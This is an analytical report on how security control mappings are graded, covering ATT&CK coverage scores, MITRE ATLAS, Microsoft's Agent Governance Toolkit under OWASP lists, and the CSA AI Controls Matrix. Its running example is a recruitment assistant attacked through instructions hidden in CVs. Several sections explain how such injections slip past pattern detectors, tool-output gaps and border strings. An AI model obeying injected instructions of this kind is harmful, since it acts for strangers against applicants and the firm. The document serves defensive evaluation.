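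Written reasons can supply some of the missing detail. *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (Bergeron and Bah, 2026) describes a mapping of more than 200 cloud security controls, with over 900 links to ATT&CK and a rationale for how each control mitigates the technique. Readers can check that reasoning against their own systems. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Bridging the Gap Between Cloud Security Controls and Adversary Behaviors*, one motive for the project was the lack of any systematic way to state how much risk these controls reduce. The links show which techniques a control addresses, but measuring the reduction in risk would still take evidence from tests or incidents.

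### ATT&CK coverage as a security score

Companies often summarise a product's ATT&CK coverage as the percentage of techniques for which it has some defence. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam et al., USENIX Security 2024) examined whether that percentage is a good measure of security.

The study covers endpoint detection products, which watch computers for signs of an attack. These products rely largely on rules, each of which searches for a specific event, such as a program clearing the system's logs. The vendor tags each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it considers relevant. The study is about these tags, so its findings do not directly test the centre's graded mappings.

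Virkud and colleagues collected rules from three commercial products in October 2022 and compared them with the 191 techniques in ATT&CK version 11. They counted a technique as covered if it had at least one rule. They then repeated the count using only rules that the vendors had scored as high risk or above.

| Product | Rules with ATT&CK tags | Techniques covered | Covered by high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
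| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk scores available |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |

Coverage halved for Splunk and Elastic when the researchers removed rules that analysts are less likely to prioritise, which means that many techniques had counted as covered only because of those rules. Carbon Black's coverage fell much less, from 55 to 46 per cent, when the researchers filtered its rules by severity instead. Sigma's 2,195 volunteer-written rules covered 79 per cent of techniques, but that figure also fell once the researchers removed the less critical rules.

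Fifty-three of the techniques had no coverage from any of the commercial products. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to find out why. The most common reason, in 21 cases, was that the available detection methods were ineffective. For example, a rule that flagged attackers studying a company's public website would also flag ordinary visitors. A vendor could raise its coverage percentage by adding such rules, but they would cause more false alarms. Another 13 techniques target systems other than the computers these products monitor.

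The researchers also checked whether products agreed with each other. They found 37 threats, such as particular malware or criminal groups, that were named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of them, no two products had any technique tag in common, and only one threat had identical tags in every product that covered it. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a criminal group does many things and two products may have rules for different ones.

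Virkud and colleagues also found that products can tag rules for nearly the same event differently. Splunk and Elastic both have a rule for suspicious uses of nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic tags its rule as a sign that an attacker is controlling the computer, while Splunk tags its rule as a sign of data theft. Both tags are defensible, but they count the same event towards different techniques, so two products with equal coverage percentages may not detect the same attacks.

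The study concludes that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts but that coverage is a poor measure of what a product can detect. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90 per cent coverage to mean "90% secure". The researchers advise buyers and insurers not to rely too heavily on such figures and want MITRE to do more to discourage the practice.

The study covered products whose rules the researchers could obtain and included no attacks, so it cannot show whether products with higher coverage stop more intrusions. But it gives good reason to distrust comparisons between vendors' percentages, since the vendors assign the tags differently and a low-priority rule counts as much as an important one.

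MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that MITRE's guidance already warned against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. One staff member argued that inconsistent tags might even be a good thing. The researchers accept that experienced analysts can cope with different explanations of an alert, but they object to adding up inconsistent tags and presenting the total as a score.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed MITRE's evaluations of endpoint products in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*. In May 2025 the centre published a method for inferring an attacker's intent from surrounding events when a technique looks like normal computer use. In its impact report, the centre also plans further work on scoring how well detection rules resist evasion, which buyers can't learn from a count of techniques.

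### ATLAS and its mitigations

ATLAS, the companion catalogue for AI systems, follows the structure of ATT&CK. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024) describes ATLAS as a catalogue of techniques from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security teams. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) reports 66 techniques and 26 mitigations in version 5.0.0.

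ATLAS links each mitigation to one or more techniques it may prevent or detect, and a technique can have several mitigations. The guide *MITRE ATLAS* gives the example of combining several models to make it harder for an attacker to discover which model family a system uses. The guide mentions no grade for the strength of these links, so a team that wants to label one "partial" or "significant" has to judge its strength itself.

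ATLAS does grade the evidence that an attack works. It labels a technique "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, and the next level up is "demonstrated". Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter techniques by this maturity level to decide which threats to prioritise. The recruitment team could use these levels to rank its risks, but a high maturity level doesn't show whether any mitigation works.

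Cunningham and Dotter also report a move to monthly ATLAS releases, and say the latest phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and 10 mitigations. Recording which release was used is therefore even more important for a mapping to ATLAS than for one to OWASP's list.

### Applying the rubric to the recruitment assistant

The separate scores for protection, detection and response suit language-model applications well. If the recruitment assistant's document check blocks a CV with hidden instructions, it can be scored as protection. If it only flags the CV and passes it to the model, it counts as detection, as does the log of tool calls. The team's single "partial" did not distinguish protection from detection.

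Scoring sub-techniques separately also helps. The document check addresses indirect injection through CVs but not instructions that a recruiter types, and a row for each route would show that. The team should be more careful about combining the two rows into one grade, because strangers control the CVs while only the firm's own staff use the chat.

Timing is less informative because any filter that inspects every request operates in real time, whether it is good or bad. Timing does distinguish filters from a daily review of the logs. However, an agent can send dozens of invitations in a few seconds, so the rubric arguably gives a next-day review too much credit by scoring it as a delay of "hours/days".

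The team would need to extend the accuracy factor to protection. A blocking filter that raises false alarms will reject honest applicants, such as a security specialist whose CV describes research on prompt injection. In the rubric, false alarms affect only the detection score, so a filter could block many such CVs and still be rated "significant" for protection.

Coverage is the hardest part to transfer, because attackers can reword an injection. Malware authors also vary their files, but a scanner can run a file and watch what it does. A filter that judges the wording of a CV has no equivalent evidence to use. Before recording high coverage, the team should therefore ask for test results that include attacks the filter's developers had not seen.

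The protection score also combines preventing an attack with minimising its impact, so it would merge the separate grades the team needs for its document filter and its permissions. The team would need its own standard for response as well, because deleting a malicious CV removes the source of the attack but cannot recall an invitation the assistant has already sent.

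## One Microsoft toolkit under two standards of evidence

Microsoft has graded its Agent Governance Toolkit, which developers add to an AI agent to control its actions, under two standards of evidence. It marked all ten risks on OWASP's list for agents "Covered". On OWASP's list for language-model applications, it found no risk fully mitigated, nine partly covered and one out of scope.

### What Microsoft claimed at the launch

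Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announced the software on 2 April 2026 as an open-source project of seven packages. The central one, a policy engine, checks each action an agent attempts against written rules before the action runs. If the recruitment assistant ran under the toolkit, its developers could write a rule against deleting applicant records, and the engine would block the deletion whatever the model had produced. Other packages verify agents' identities, restrict their privileges and shut down agents that misbehave.

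Microsoft called this the first toolkit to "address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks", meaning the Top 10 for Agentic Applications that OWASP published in December 2025. The announcement lists at least one feature for each risk. For goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes an agent's goal, it lists a classifier that judges intent. For rogue agents, which act outside their assigned scope, it lists isolation, a declining trust score and an "automated kill switch". Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026) repeated the next day that the toolkit maps to all ten risks.

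To "address" a risk could mean stopping an attack or just having a feature related to it. Microsoft's *OWASP COMPLIANCE*, the agent mapping in the toolkit's documentation, has the label "Covered" in all ten rows. In its short code example for goal hijacking, an agent with read-only permission tries to delete a production database. The policy engine refuses, and a comment reads "goal hijack prevented". The engine has prevented the deletion, but the attacker has still changed the agent's goal, and the agent can keep pursuing it through any action the policy allows.

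Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not recognise harmful sequences of individually allowed actions. For example, if a policy lets an agent read a database and post to the workplace chat service Slack, the agent can read the customer list and post it in a public channel. The toolkit also does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, according to the same document. The agent mapping refers readers to these limitations just below the table of labels, so a customer who receives only the table would miss them.

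### A mapping with a higher evidence standard

Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (April 2026) maps the toolkit to the other OWASP list. Microsoft scanned the code twice, independently, and recorded the file and line number of each mitigation it found. It looked more closely wherever the two scans disagreed, then tried to bypass every claimed mitigation, checked the citations, and looked for missed risks.

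Microsoft explains that the agent mapping used a lower standard, "capability presence", under which a risk gets its label if the software contains a relevant feature. The LLM mapping required "verified enforcement", which means confirming that the feature can block or change an action and testing whether an attacker can get around it. Microsoft says that testing the agent mapping the same way "would likely surface comparable detection-without-enforcement gaps".

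*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2026), a 26 February mapping of the toolkit's policy-engine package, marks goal hijacking "Fully Covered". The first module it cites is PromptInjectionDetector, which searches text for injected instructions. In April, the LLM mapping found that none of the toolkit's adapters, which connect it to particular frameworks for building agents, called this module before an action. The module existed on both dates, but only the lower standard, used in February, accepted its existence as sufficient evidence. The February label also cited two other modules, so it did not depend on the detector alone.

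The higher standard also has limits. Microsoft does not name the people or tools that ran the scans. It gives a yes, no or partial verdict for most types of attack, but it does not report how many attempts were made or what share of test attacks achieved their goal (the attack success rate). The result is therefore closer to a careful code review than to a measurement of how well the toolkit resists attack.

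It is also hard to tell exactly which software the findings describe. The scans covered four packages, while the announcement describes seven. The mapping gives the toolkit's version as 1.1.0, but Microsoft's *Releases* shows version 3.2.0 on 22 April 2026.

### Two rows marked "Partial"

The prompt-injection row breaks the risk into eight categories of technique and marks three as covered.

| Category | Covered |
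|---|---|
| Direct instructions in English that use known phrases | Yes |
| Instructions hidden in one common encoding | Yes |
| Leaks of a marker planted in the system prompt | Yes |
| Paraphrased instructions | No |
| Instructions in other languages | No |
| Instructions in content that a tool returns | No |
| Certain other encodings | No |
| Settings that exempt too much text from inspection | No |

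Three out of eight is a count of categories, and the toolkit may stop more or less than 37.5 per cent of injections because attackers use some categories more often than others. An attacker also needs only one category that works. Rephrasing an instruction is enough to get past the detector, which matches fixed patterns of text.

The planted marker does a different job from the other two covered categories. A developer puts a unique string in the system prompt, and the software raises an alarm if it finds that string elsewhere. This can reveal a leak, but it does not stop an injected instruction. Microsoft says in one passage that the software checks users' input and in another that it checks the visible output. If it checks only input, it will detect a leak only when somebody types the marker back into the application.

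The most serious gap for the recruitment assistant is that the detector does not screen content returned by tools. CVs reach the model that way, so an instruction hidden in one would bypass the detector. Connecting the detector to the adapter would not help, because that would screen only the user's input. "Partial" may be a fair label for the toolkit's defences against injection in general, but it overstates how well they protect this application against injection by strangers.

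Microsoft recommends adding LlamaFirewall, a detector from Meta, to catch paraphrases and other languages. The toolkit can combine LlamaFirewall's results with its own, but it falls back to its own checks if LlamaFirewall isn't installed. A team that lists LlamaFirewall as a control should therefore file evidence that it is installed and running, because a line in the toolkit's settings doesn't show that.

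Even the three "yes" entries show only that the detector can recognise these attacks when it runs. According to the April mapping, no adapter called it before an action, so a developer who only installed the toolkit would have got no protection from the detector.

Excessive agency is also labeled "Partial", but the controls behind it are much stronger. Microsoft confirmed that the toolkit can block any tool that isn't on an approved list, cap tool calls in a session, and hold calls until a person approves them. A fourth control automatically blocks agents that behave abnormally, but only in the adapter for Microsoft Agent Framework.

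The remaining three of the seven categories were not covered. Other adapters could flag an abnormal agent but not block it, and no code acted on the results of a module that checks how many files or lines an agent changes. The kill switch worked only when a person entered a command, although the launch announcement that same month had called it "automated". This matters because an agent can make dozens of calls before anyone enters the command.

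The recruitment team could use the confirmed controls straight away. If it leaves the invitation tool off the approved list, an injected instruction cannot trigger that tool through the toolkit. If it keeps the tool, the default cap of ten calls limits a misled assistant to nine invitations after one database search. The general approval setting applies to every tool call, including harmless searches, so recruiters might soon approve requests without reading them. The toolkit's gateway for tool calls has a narrower setting that requires approval only for sensitive tools.

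Both rows have the single label "Partial", even though the excessive-agency row contains several controls that block actions and the prompt-injection row consists mostly of detection. MITRE's separate scores for protection and detection would have shown this difference better.

### Detection without enforcement

Under six of the ten risks, Microsoft found modules that detect a problem but are not connected to the code that could stop it. Most adapters share a common base, which runs one check before each action and another afterwards. A detector contributes to enforcement only if its result reaches one of these checks and the check can halt execution. In the following examples from April 2026, the connection was missing at different points.

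| What the module does | What happened to its result |
|---|---|
| Searches text for injected instructions | No adapter called the module before an action |
| Tracks the use of tokens | It sent warnings but never stopped the agent |
| Limits the rate of requests | No adapter used the module |
| Checks how many files or lines an agent changes | It gave advice that no other code read |
| Looks for suspicious third-party components | It reported findings but blocked nothing |
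| Looks for hidden instructions in descriptions of tools | The gateway did not use the findings when deciding on tool calls |
| Compares an agent's output with a baseline | It recorded the difference and let the output pass |

Microsoft does not say which six risks it means. Its summary of the main gaps lists at least seven risks with an unconnected module or a check that cannot block, so the count of six seems approximate.

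Another control was connected but could not work. The toolkit lets a developer refuse actions when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, 0.8 by default. Microsoft found that no adapter supplied a confidence value, so the check had nothing to compare with the threshold. A reviewer would find the feature in the code, with a clear name and a sensible default, but would have to trace the source of the confidence value to discover that the check did nothing.

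Microsoft writes that it kept detection separate intentionally, to leave enforcement decisions to the people who run the agent. That can be reasonable, because a team may want to count false alarms for a few weeks before it lets a filter reject anyone. But in the launch announcement, Microsoft argues for making security the default because "Optional security tends to go unadopted". By that argument, developers who have to connect a detector themselves will often not do it.

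Microsoft's proposed repair takes account of both concerns. The common base would connect the modules automatically, and developers could control each one through a policy setting. Detection of injected instructions would be on by default. Microsoft expected this change to close gaps under five risks. It also proposed an order for the checks, with the rate limit first so that the toolkit does not inspect text from requests it would refuse anyway.

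The adapter for Microsoft Agent Framework already enforced more than the other adapters, including policies and privilege limits. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, May 2026) recommends using the toolkit with that framework to enforce policy while agents run. Someone who reads the post but builds on a different framework may not get the same enforcement. An inventory row for the toolkit should therefore name the adapter as well as the version.

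Configuration matters just as much. If nobody loads a policy file, the policy engine allows every action, and a dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft credits an outside analysis by Periculo with identifying this risk. It recommends a strict mode, in which the engine refuses everything the rules do not expressly permit, and a command that checks which policies the engine has loaded. That command's output would be good evidence for the recruitment team to file.

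### How far the two mappings can be compared

Different evidence standards only partly explain why the toolkit received ten "Covered" labels on the agent list but no full mitigation on the LLM list. The toolkit controls what agents do, and Microsoft writes that its match with the agent list was "by design". The LLM list includes risks that such software can hardly influence, such as poisoned training data and model theft. The toolkit would probably have scored lower on the LLM list even under the same standard.

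The labels vary even where the toolkit cannot address the original risk. Microsoft labeled model theft "Gap" because the toolkit does not host models. The toolkit does not manage training either, but Microsoft labeled training data poisoning "Partial" because one module guards the data an agent stores while running. That module may be useful, but a customer who reads "Partial" beside "Training Data Poisoning" would expect some protection for the training data.

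A fairer comparison is possible for four pairs of risks that Microsoft identifies as overlapping, and it can use a newer agent mapping. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* assesses the ten risks on the OWASP list and an eleventh called Agent Untraceability. It grades eight "Full" and three "Partial". The mapping has no date, but its file paths use a folder layout introduced in version 3.3.0 on 27 April 2026, so the current text is probably no older than that. Microsoft's *Compliance*, the index to all the toolkit's mappings, calls the eleven-risk version canonical.

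| Risk on the LLM list | Risk on the agent list | LLM mapping | Ten-risk agent mapping | Eleven-risk agent mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack | Partial | Covered | Full |
| Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Partial | Covered | Partial |
| Insecure Plugin Design | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Partial | Covered | Full |
| Excessive Agency | Rogue Agents | Partial | Covered | Full |

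The first pair, goal hijacking and prompt injection, shows the effect of the evidence standard most clearly. In the eleven-risk mapping, a filter that checks incoming messages against patterns from a policy file gets "Full". In the LLM mapping, a pattern-based detector gets only "Partial", because attackers can avoid the patterns by rephrasing. Injection is only one way to hijack a goal, but a filter that misses paraphrased injections also misses hijacks that use them, so it is hard to see what justifies "Full".

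Supply chain is the only pair that Microsoft describes as the same risk. The LLM mapping and the eleven-risk mapping both label coverage "Partial", but they contradict each other on whether the toolkit produces a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that helps users find vulnerable ones. The LLM mapping lists this as a feature, while the eleven-risk mapping lists its absence as a known gap.

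Human approval is another example. According to the eleven-risk mapping, the toolkit has no built-in approval workflow, but the LLM mapping records working approval controls, and the release notes for 27 April list approval workflows among the additions. So at least one "known gap" in the canonical mapping seems to be a feature that its makers overlooked or that was added after they wrote the entry. Labels can understate coverage as well as overstate it when nobody checks them against the current code.

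Microsoft also maps the toolkit to OWASP's list of ten risks for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports seven of the risks as fully covered and three as partially covered. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10* notes that OWASP's list was still a beta version. Someone could therefore cite a Microsoft document for any of four scores against OWASP: ten out of ten, eight out of eleven, seven out of ten or none out of ten.

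In *Securing MCP*, Microsoft supports its claim about the agent list by citing the toolkit's automated tests, which numbered more than 9,500 according to the launch announcement. These tests are useful for catching mistakes when developers change the code. But a test can call a detector directly and pass even if no adapter ever calls that detector, so the number of tests gives little assurance about enforcement.

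### Defects, repairs and labels that stayed the same

The LLM mapping was useful even though it gave the toolkit no top grades. Its most urgent finding was a defect in the toolkit's audit log of agents' actions. In April 2026, the gateway by default recorded the full parameters of every tool call without removing personal data, passwords or access tokens. Microsoft concluded that the log could leak data and prioritized the repair.

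The recruitment team had listed a log of all tool calls as a control against prompt injection. If the team used the toolkit's gateway for that log, the log would record the applicant's name and email address for every invitation. The gateway's logging would then provide the control listed for prompt injection but create a risk of sensitive information disclosure, which is another row in the inventory.

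Microsoft proposed a setting, off by default, that would remove sensitive patterns from the log before storing it. Microsoft also recommended that the gateway recognise more kinds of personal data, since it looked for only two, and apply the same checks to the model's output.

Later releases contain changes that bear on these findings, but none clearly closes them:

- *RELEASE NOTES v3.1.0* describes a change that limits audit logs to approved fields. Microsoft's *Changelog* places the change in the output of a component called agentmesh, so it may not affect the gateway's log.
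- Version 3.3.0, of 27 April 2026, added policy checks at four stages, including after a tool call and before output. These could supply some of the missing enforcement.
- Version 3.6.0, of 12 May, added detection of personal data in the gateway.
- Version 4.0.0, of 1 June, extended the removal of credentials across four programming languages.

The release notes up to version 4.1.0, of 9 June, do not mention the LLM mapping or report that its gaps are closed. The mapping is still dated April 2026 and has the same labels. "Partial" may now be too harsh for some rows, but only inspecting the current code would settle that. The mapping's line numbers may no longer help, because Microsoft rearranged the folders in April and merged 45 Python packages into five in June.

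The notes for version 3.6.0 also state that the toolkit's privilege rings, which are meant to confine each agent to a level of access, had previously been "stubs", or placeholder code that does not yet do the work. The launch announcement had cited the rings against two risks on the agent list. The LLM mapping had counted them among the toolkit's strongest enforcement, although they do not appear in its table of verified techniques for excessive agency. The toolkit has several components and languages, so the notes may refer to a different version of the rings. If they refer to the same one, the higher standard of evidence did not prevent the mistaken claim either.

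Microsoft reports two past incidents in the toolkit that it traced to stubs, which were trust-verification functions that approved every request. An inventory based on whether a capability is present would have given those functions full credit.

The dates and editions on the mappings need checking too. The ten-risk agent mapping is dated March 2026 but describes encrypted messaging that Microsoft released on 22 April, so somebody edited it without changing the date. The LLM mapping names the 2025 edition of the OWASP list at the top but, according to a note below, uses the 2023 categories. Its "LLM08: Partial" therefore refers to excessive agency, whereas LLM08 in the 2025 edition covers vector and embedding weaknesses. Microsoft adds preliminary notes on the two categories new in 2025 and marks both "Partial". The mapping predates the August 2026 edition.

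Three of the mappings, including the one to the LLM list, open with a disclaimer that they are internal self-assessments and not a "validated certification or third-party audit". They tell organisations to carry out their own assessments with qualified auditors. The ten-risk agent mapping, which has the highest labels, lacks that disclaimer. The release notes for versions 3.6.0 and 3.7.0 include a command to "confirm OWASP ASI 2026 compliance", which a hurried customer could mistake for an outside assessment.

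Because the code is public, a customer with a capable engineer can check whether an adapter calls a particular detector instead of taking the labels on trust. This is rarely possible with a closed product. The customer would also have to check its own adapter and policy files, since Microsoft's self-assessment does not examine them. Microsoft asks anyone who finds a mismatch between the software and a mapping to report it.

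## The CSA AI Controls Matrix: mapping one framework onto another

Microsoft's mappings link a piece of software to lists of risks. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has mapped its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for AI systems, to other standards. An organisation that follows one standard can use such a mapping to see how much of another it already meets.

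Version 1.1 of the matrix contains 247 control objectives in 18 subject areas, called domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Each objective briefly states something an organisation should have in place. The matrix includes everything in CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so many entries concern ordinary matters such as backups, encryption keys and access to buildings. The Model Security domain, with 13 controls, covers threats to the AI models themselves.

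The new version has only four more controls than the last. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* gives more weight to the accompanying material, which includes a questionnaire, guidelines for implementers and auditors, and the mappings.

### What one entry contains

Each entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) has a code, a title and the text of the control. It also has five other attributes: the type of control, who is responsible for it, which part of the system's architecture it concerns, which stages of a model's life it applies to, and which threats it addresses. According to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, the type shows whether a control applies only to AI or also to cloud services.

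Five kinds of organisation can be responsible: the model developer, the platform that connects models to other software, the application provider, the cloud host and the customer. The recruitment team built its own assistant, so it would use the guidelines for application providers.

The control closest to prompt injection is AIS-15, in the application and interface security domain. It requires mechanisms that enable the model "to clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". In the recruitment assistant, the recruiter's question is a user instruction, the CVs are data, and the scoring rules are system instructions.

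The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* suggests border strings, which are fixed character sequences that separate one kind of text from another. The assistant could put one before and after every CV, and its system prompt could tell the model to treat everything between them as data. The guidelines also recommend standard templates and tests with hostile inputs. However, four of the six recommendations shared by all providers concern roles, documents, reviews and training, and a team could follow these without changing how the assistant handles a CV.

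An applicant who guesses the border string can put it in a CV so that the text after it seems to come from outside the document. The model may also obey a hidden instruction that stays between the strings because, as David C explained, the model has no separate category for instructions. If he is right, no team can fully meet the wording of AIS-15, so an assessor has to decide how much separation is enough.

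The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to interview the people responsible and obtain a full list of the application's AI features. They should check that list against the code and product documents, then choose a sample of features according to risk. For each one, they should inspect how the application builds its prompts and try to break the separation between instructions and data, for example by entering border strings or putting instructions into data fields. These tests would provide evidence of whether the control works in the team's own application. The guidelines set no minimum number of attacks and no acceptable success rate, so two auditors could follow them and demand very different results.

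### What the gap labels compare

CSA's mappings use a much lower standard of evidence than its audit guidelines. For each control in the matrix, reviewers look for a matching requirement in another framework and label the result "no gap", "partial gap" or "full gap". The Cloud Security Alliance described the method in an earlier mapping between its cloud matrix and ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security. Reviewers identified gaps in the ISO standard relative to the matrix, then listed the compensating controls that an organisation would have to add. Under this method, the labels have the following meanings:

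- **No gap:** the other framework already requires what the matrix control requires.
- **Partial gap:** the other framework requires some of it.
- **Full gap:** the other framework requires none of it.

In the recruitment team's inventory, "gap" would therefore mean that the team has no control against a risk, while in CSA's table it means that a second document has no matching text. Reviewers can assign all 247 labels without examining any system. CSA also publishes drafts for comment, and its *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* invites the public to check whether that mapping is accurate and complete. Such a review can catch a misread clause, but it cannot show that a control stops an attack.

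The table gives Bregkou's figures for the five mappings. BSI AIC4 is a German government catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. The last row combines NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with AI 600-1, its companion document on generative AI.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | CSA's rating of alignment |
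|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) | 5 stars, highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) | 4 stars, high |
| AIUC-1 (second quarter of 2026) | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) | 4 stars, high |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) | 3 stars, moderate |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) | 2 stars, lower |

### Why AIUC-1 has 104 full gaps and four stars

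AIUC-1 has more full gaps than the EU AI Act but a higher rating, and it has the same rating as ISO/IEC 42001, which has only five full gaps. Bregkou explains that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps are deliberate, because AIUC-1 covers the security, safety and reliability of agents and leaves general security to ISO 27001, ISO 27701 (a related privacy standard) and SOC 2 (a type of audit report). The 97 controls concern matters such as physical security, staff, employees' devices and business continuity.

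Her other reason is that AIUC-1 resembles the matrix where their subjects overlap. AIUC-1 has no full gaps in threat and vulnerability management, and it covers application security, data protection and model security well. Of the 150 controls left after removing the 97 deliberate exclusions, 47 per cent have no gap, 49 per cent a partial gap and 5 per cent a full gap. These figures are much closer to those for ISO/IEC 42001, so four stars is a defensible rating of how well the two documents fit together.

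CSA does not apply this reasoning evenly. Bregkou also calls the full gaps in the NIST row "expected and by design", because NIST leaves infrastructure security to SP 800-53, but the NIST documents still get two stars. She describes them as risk frameworks, not catalogues of controls, and only 7 per cent of the matrix has a complete match in them. These reasons may explain the lower rating, but she gives no formula for the stars, so readers cannot tell how much each one counted.

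The remaining seven full gaps are specific to AI. Bregkou names five of them:

- separating instructions from data to counter prompt injection (AIS-15)
- storing models in a safe file format (MDS-13)
- checking that training data is relevant and suitably varied (DSP-24)
- testing the response to AI incidents (SEF-04)
- listing the components of an AI service (STA-09)

These gaps count the same as any others in the percentages. If AIUC-1 adopted AIS-15, its full gaps would fall from 104 to 103, and the table would still show 42 per cent. Adopting the matrix's control on the security of data-centre cables would have the same effect, but AIS-15 matters far more for the recruitment assistant, which reads documents from strangers.

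Agents with an AIUC-1 certificate may still have some defence against injection, despite the full gap on AIS-15. Bregkou describes the missing item as prompt injection "as a positive control", which suggests that AIUC-1 does not require developers to build the separation. It may deal with injection in other ways, such as testing the agent.

The deliberate gaps also matter to a customer. If a supplier holds an AIUC-1 certificate but no ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report, the customer has no outside evidence about the supplier's backups, even if there are good reasons for leaving backups out of AIUC-1. The exclusions justify rating the framework more leniently, but not the supplier.

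### Five relationships between requirements

"Partial gap" doesn't specify how two requirements overlap. In the NIST report IR 8477, Scarfone and colleagues offer more precise terms based on set theory. The mapper treats each requirement as a set of contents and chooses one of five relationships between them. In this invented example, requirement A is "log every tool call".

| Requirement B | Relationship of A to B | Reason |
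|---|---|---|
| Keep a record of each tool call | Equal | Both require the same thing |
| Log every tool call and every user's question | Subset of | B contains all of A and more |
| Log every call to the invitation tool | Superset of | A contains all of B and more |
| Log every call to the invitation tool and every user's question | Intersects with | They overlap, and each has something the other lacks |
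| Lock the server room | No relationship | They have nothing in common |

The mapper must also state whether the comparison concerns wording, meaning or results. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST statements that are almost identical except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The statements intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. Even the precise terms therefore depend on interpretation. The NIST glossary entry *Relationship* defines the term as the comparison that the mapping's developer "asserts".

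CSA's labels translate roughly into this scheme. "No gap" means the matrix control is equal to the other framework's text or a subset of it, and "full gap" means the two are unrelated. "Partial gap" could mean that the matrix control is a superset of the other text or that the two intersect. If it is a superset, an organisation that already follows the other framework only has to add what is missing. If the two intersect, the organisation also has to work out which part of its existing work doesn't apply to the matrix control.

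### Why coverage depends on direction

A team that logs every tool call also meets the narrower requirement to log calls to the invitation tool, but logging only those calls does not meet the wider requirement. Coverage between whole frameworks also depends on the direction of the comparison. If a list of ten requirements includes all four requirements of a shorter list, the long list covers 100 per cent of the short one, while the short list covers 40 per cent of the long one.

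The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* gives figures for CSA's cloud matrix and ISO 27002, a catalogue of security controls. Work done for the cloud matrix provides evidence for 69 of the 93 ISO controls, or 74.2 per cent. In the other direction, work done for ISO 27002 provides evidence for 111 of the 197 cloud-matrix controls, or 56.3 per cent. The Art of Service sells these reports, and its individual judgements may be open to dispute, but the example shows how much coverage can depend on the direction of the mapping.

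The 28 per cent for AIUC-1 is the share of the matrix that AIUC-1 fully covers. This fits the stated purpose of Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping*, which is to help organisations certified under AIUC-1 meet the requirements of the matrix. CSA's table doesn't give the share of AIUC-1 that the matrix fully covers, which is the figure needed by a company that has implemented the matrix and now wants an AIUC-1 certificate.

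Bregkou moves between the two directions when she recommends the 247 controls as practical guidance for organisations seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification and cites the figures of 59 per cent with no gap and 2 per cent with a full gap. These figures show that the ISO standard touches on nearly everything in the matrix, but an organisation seeking certification needs to know whether the matrix covers everything in the standard. The table cannot reveal any gap in the matrix, because it counts only what other frameworks lack.

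### Why chained mappings can go wrong

A team may find a mapping from A to B and another from B to C, and infer a link from A to C. This can connect requirements that have nothing in common:

- **A:** mark CVs as untrusted text and log every tool call.
- **B:** log every tool call and back up the logs.
- **C:** back up the logs and practise restoring them.

A and B share the logging of tool calls, and B and C share the backups, but A and C share nothing. Someone who followed both links could cite practice at restoring logs as a defence against hidden instructions in CVs.

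Some mappings can be safely chained. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, provided that the mappers compared the same thing and used the same version of B. Two "intersects with" links or two "partial gap" labels don't support any conclusion about how A relates to C. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way as B supports C, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. They also explain that software cannot automatically convert "intersects with" into "supports", because the link records an overlap but not its type.

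Decisions about scope also carry over. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *The CSA CCM Mapping Scope* describes the centre's mapping of the cloud matrix to ATT&CK, which concentrates on technical and operational controls and leaves out policies and procedures. Anyone who goes from the AI matrix through the cloud matrix to ATT&CK will find no attack techniques linked to those policies and procedures, because the centre did not look for any.

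An error in one mapping can also spread through a chain of mappings. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* maps an earlier version of the matrix to NIST's SP 800-53 and reports average coverage of 74.4 per cent over 243 controls. Its row for AIS-15 has the right title, but the explanation is about fairness testing, explainability and human oversight, none of which separates instructions from data. The row for AI sandboxing (running tools in isolation) is about simulated attacks, and the row for protecting caches is about where models come from.

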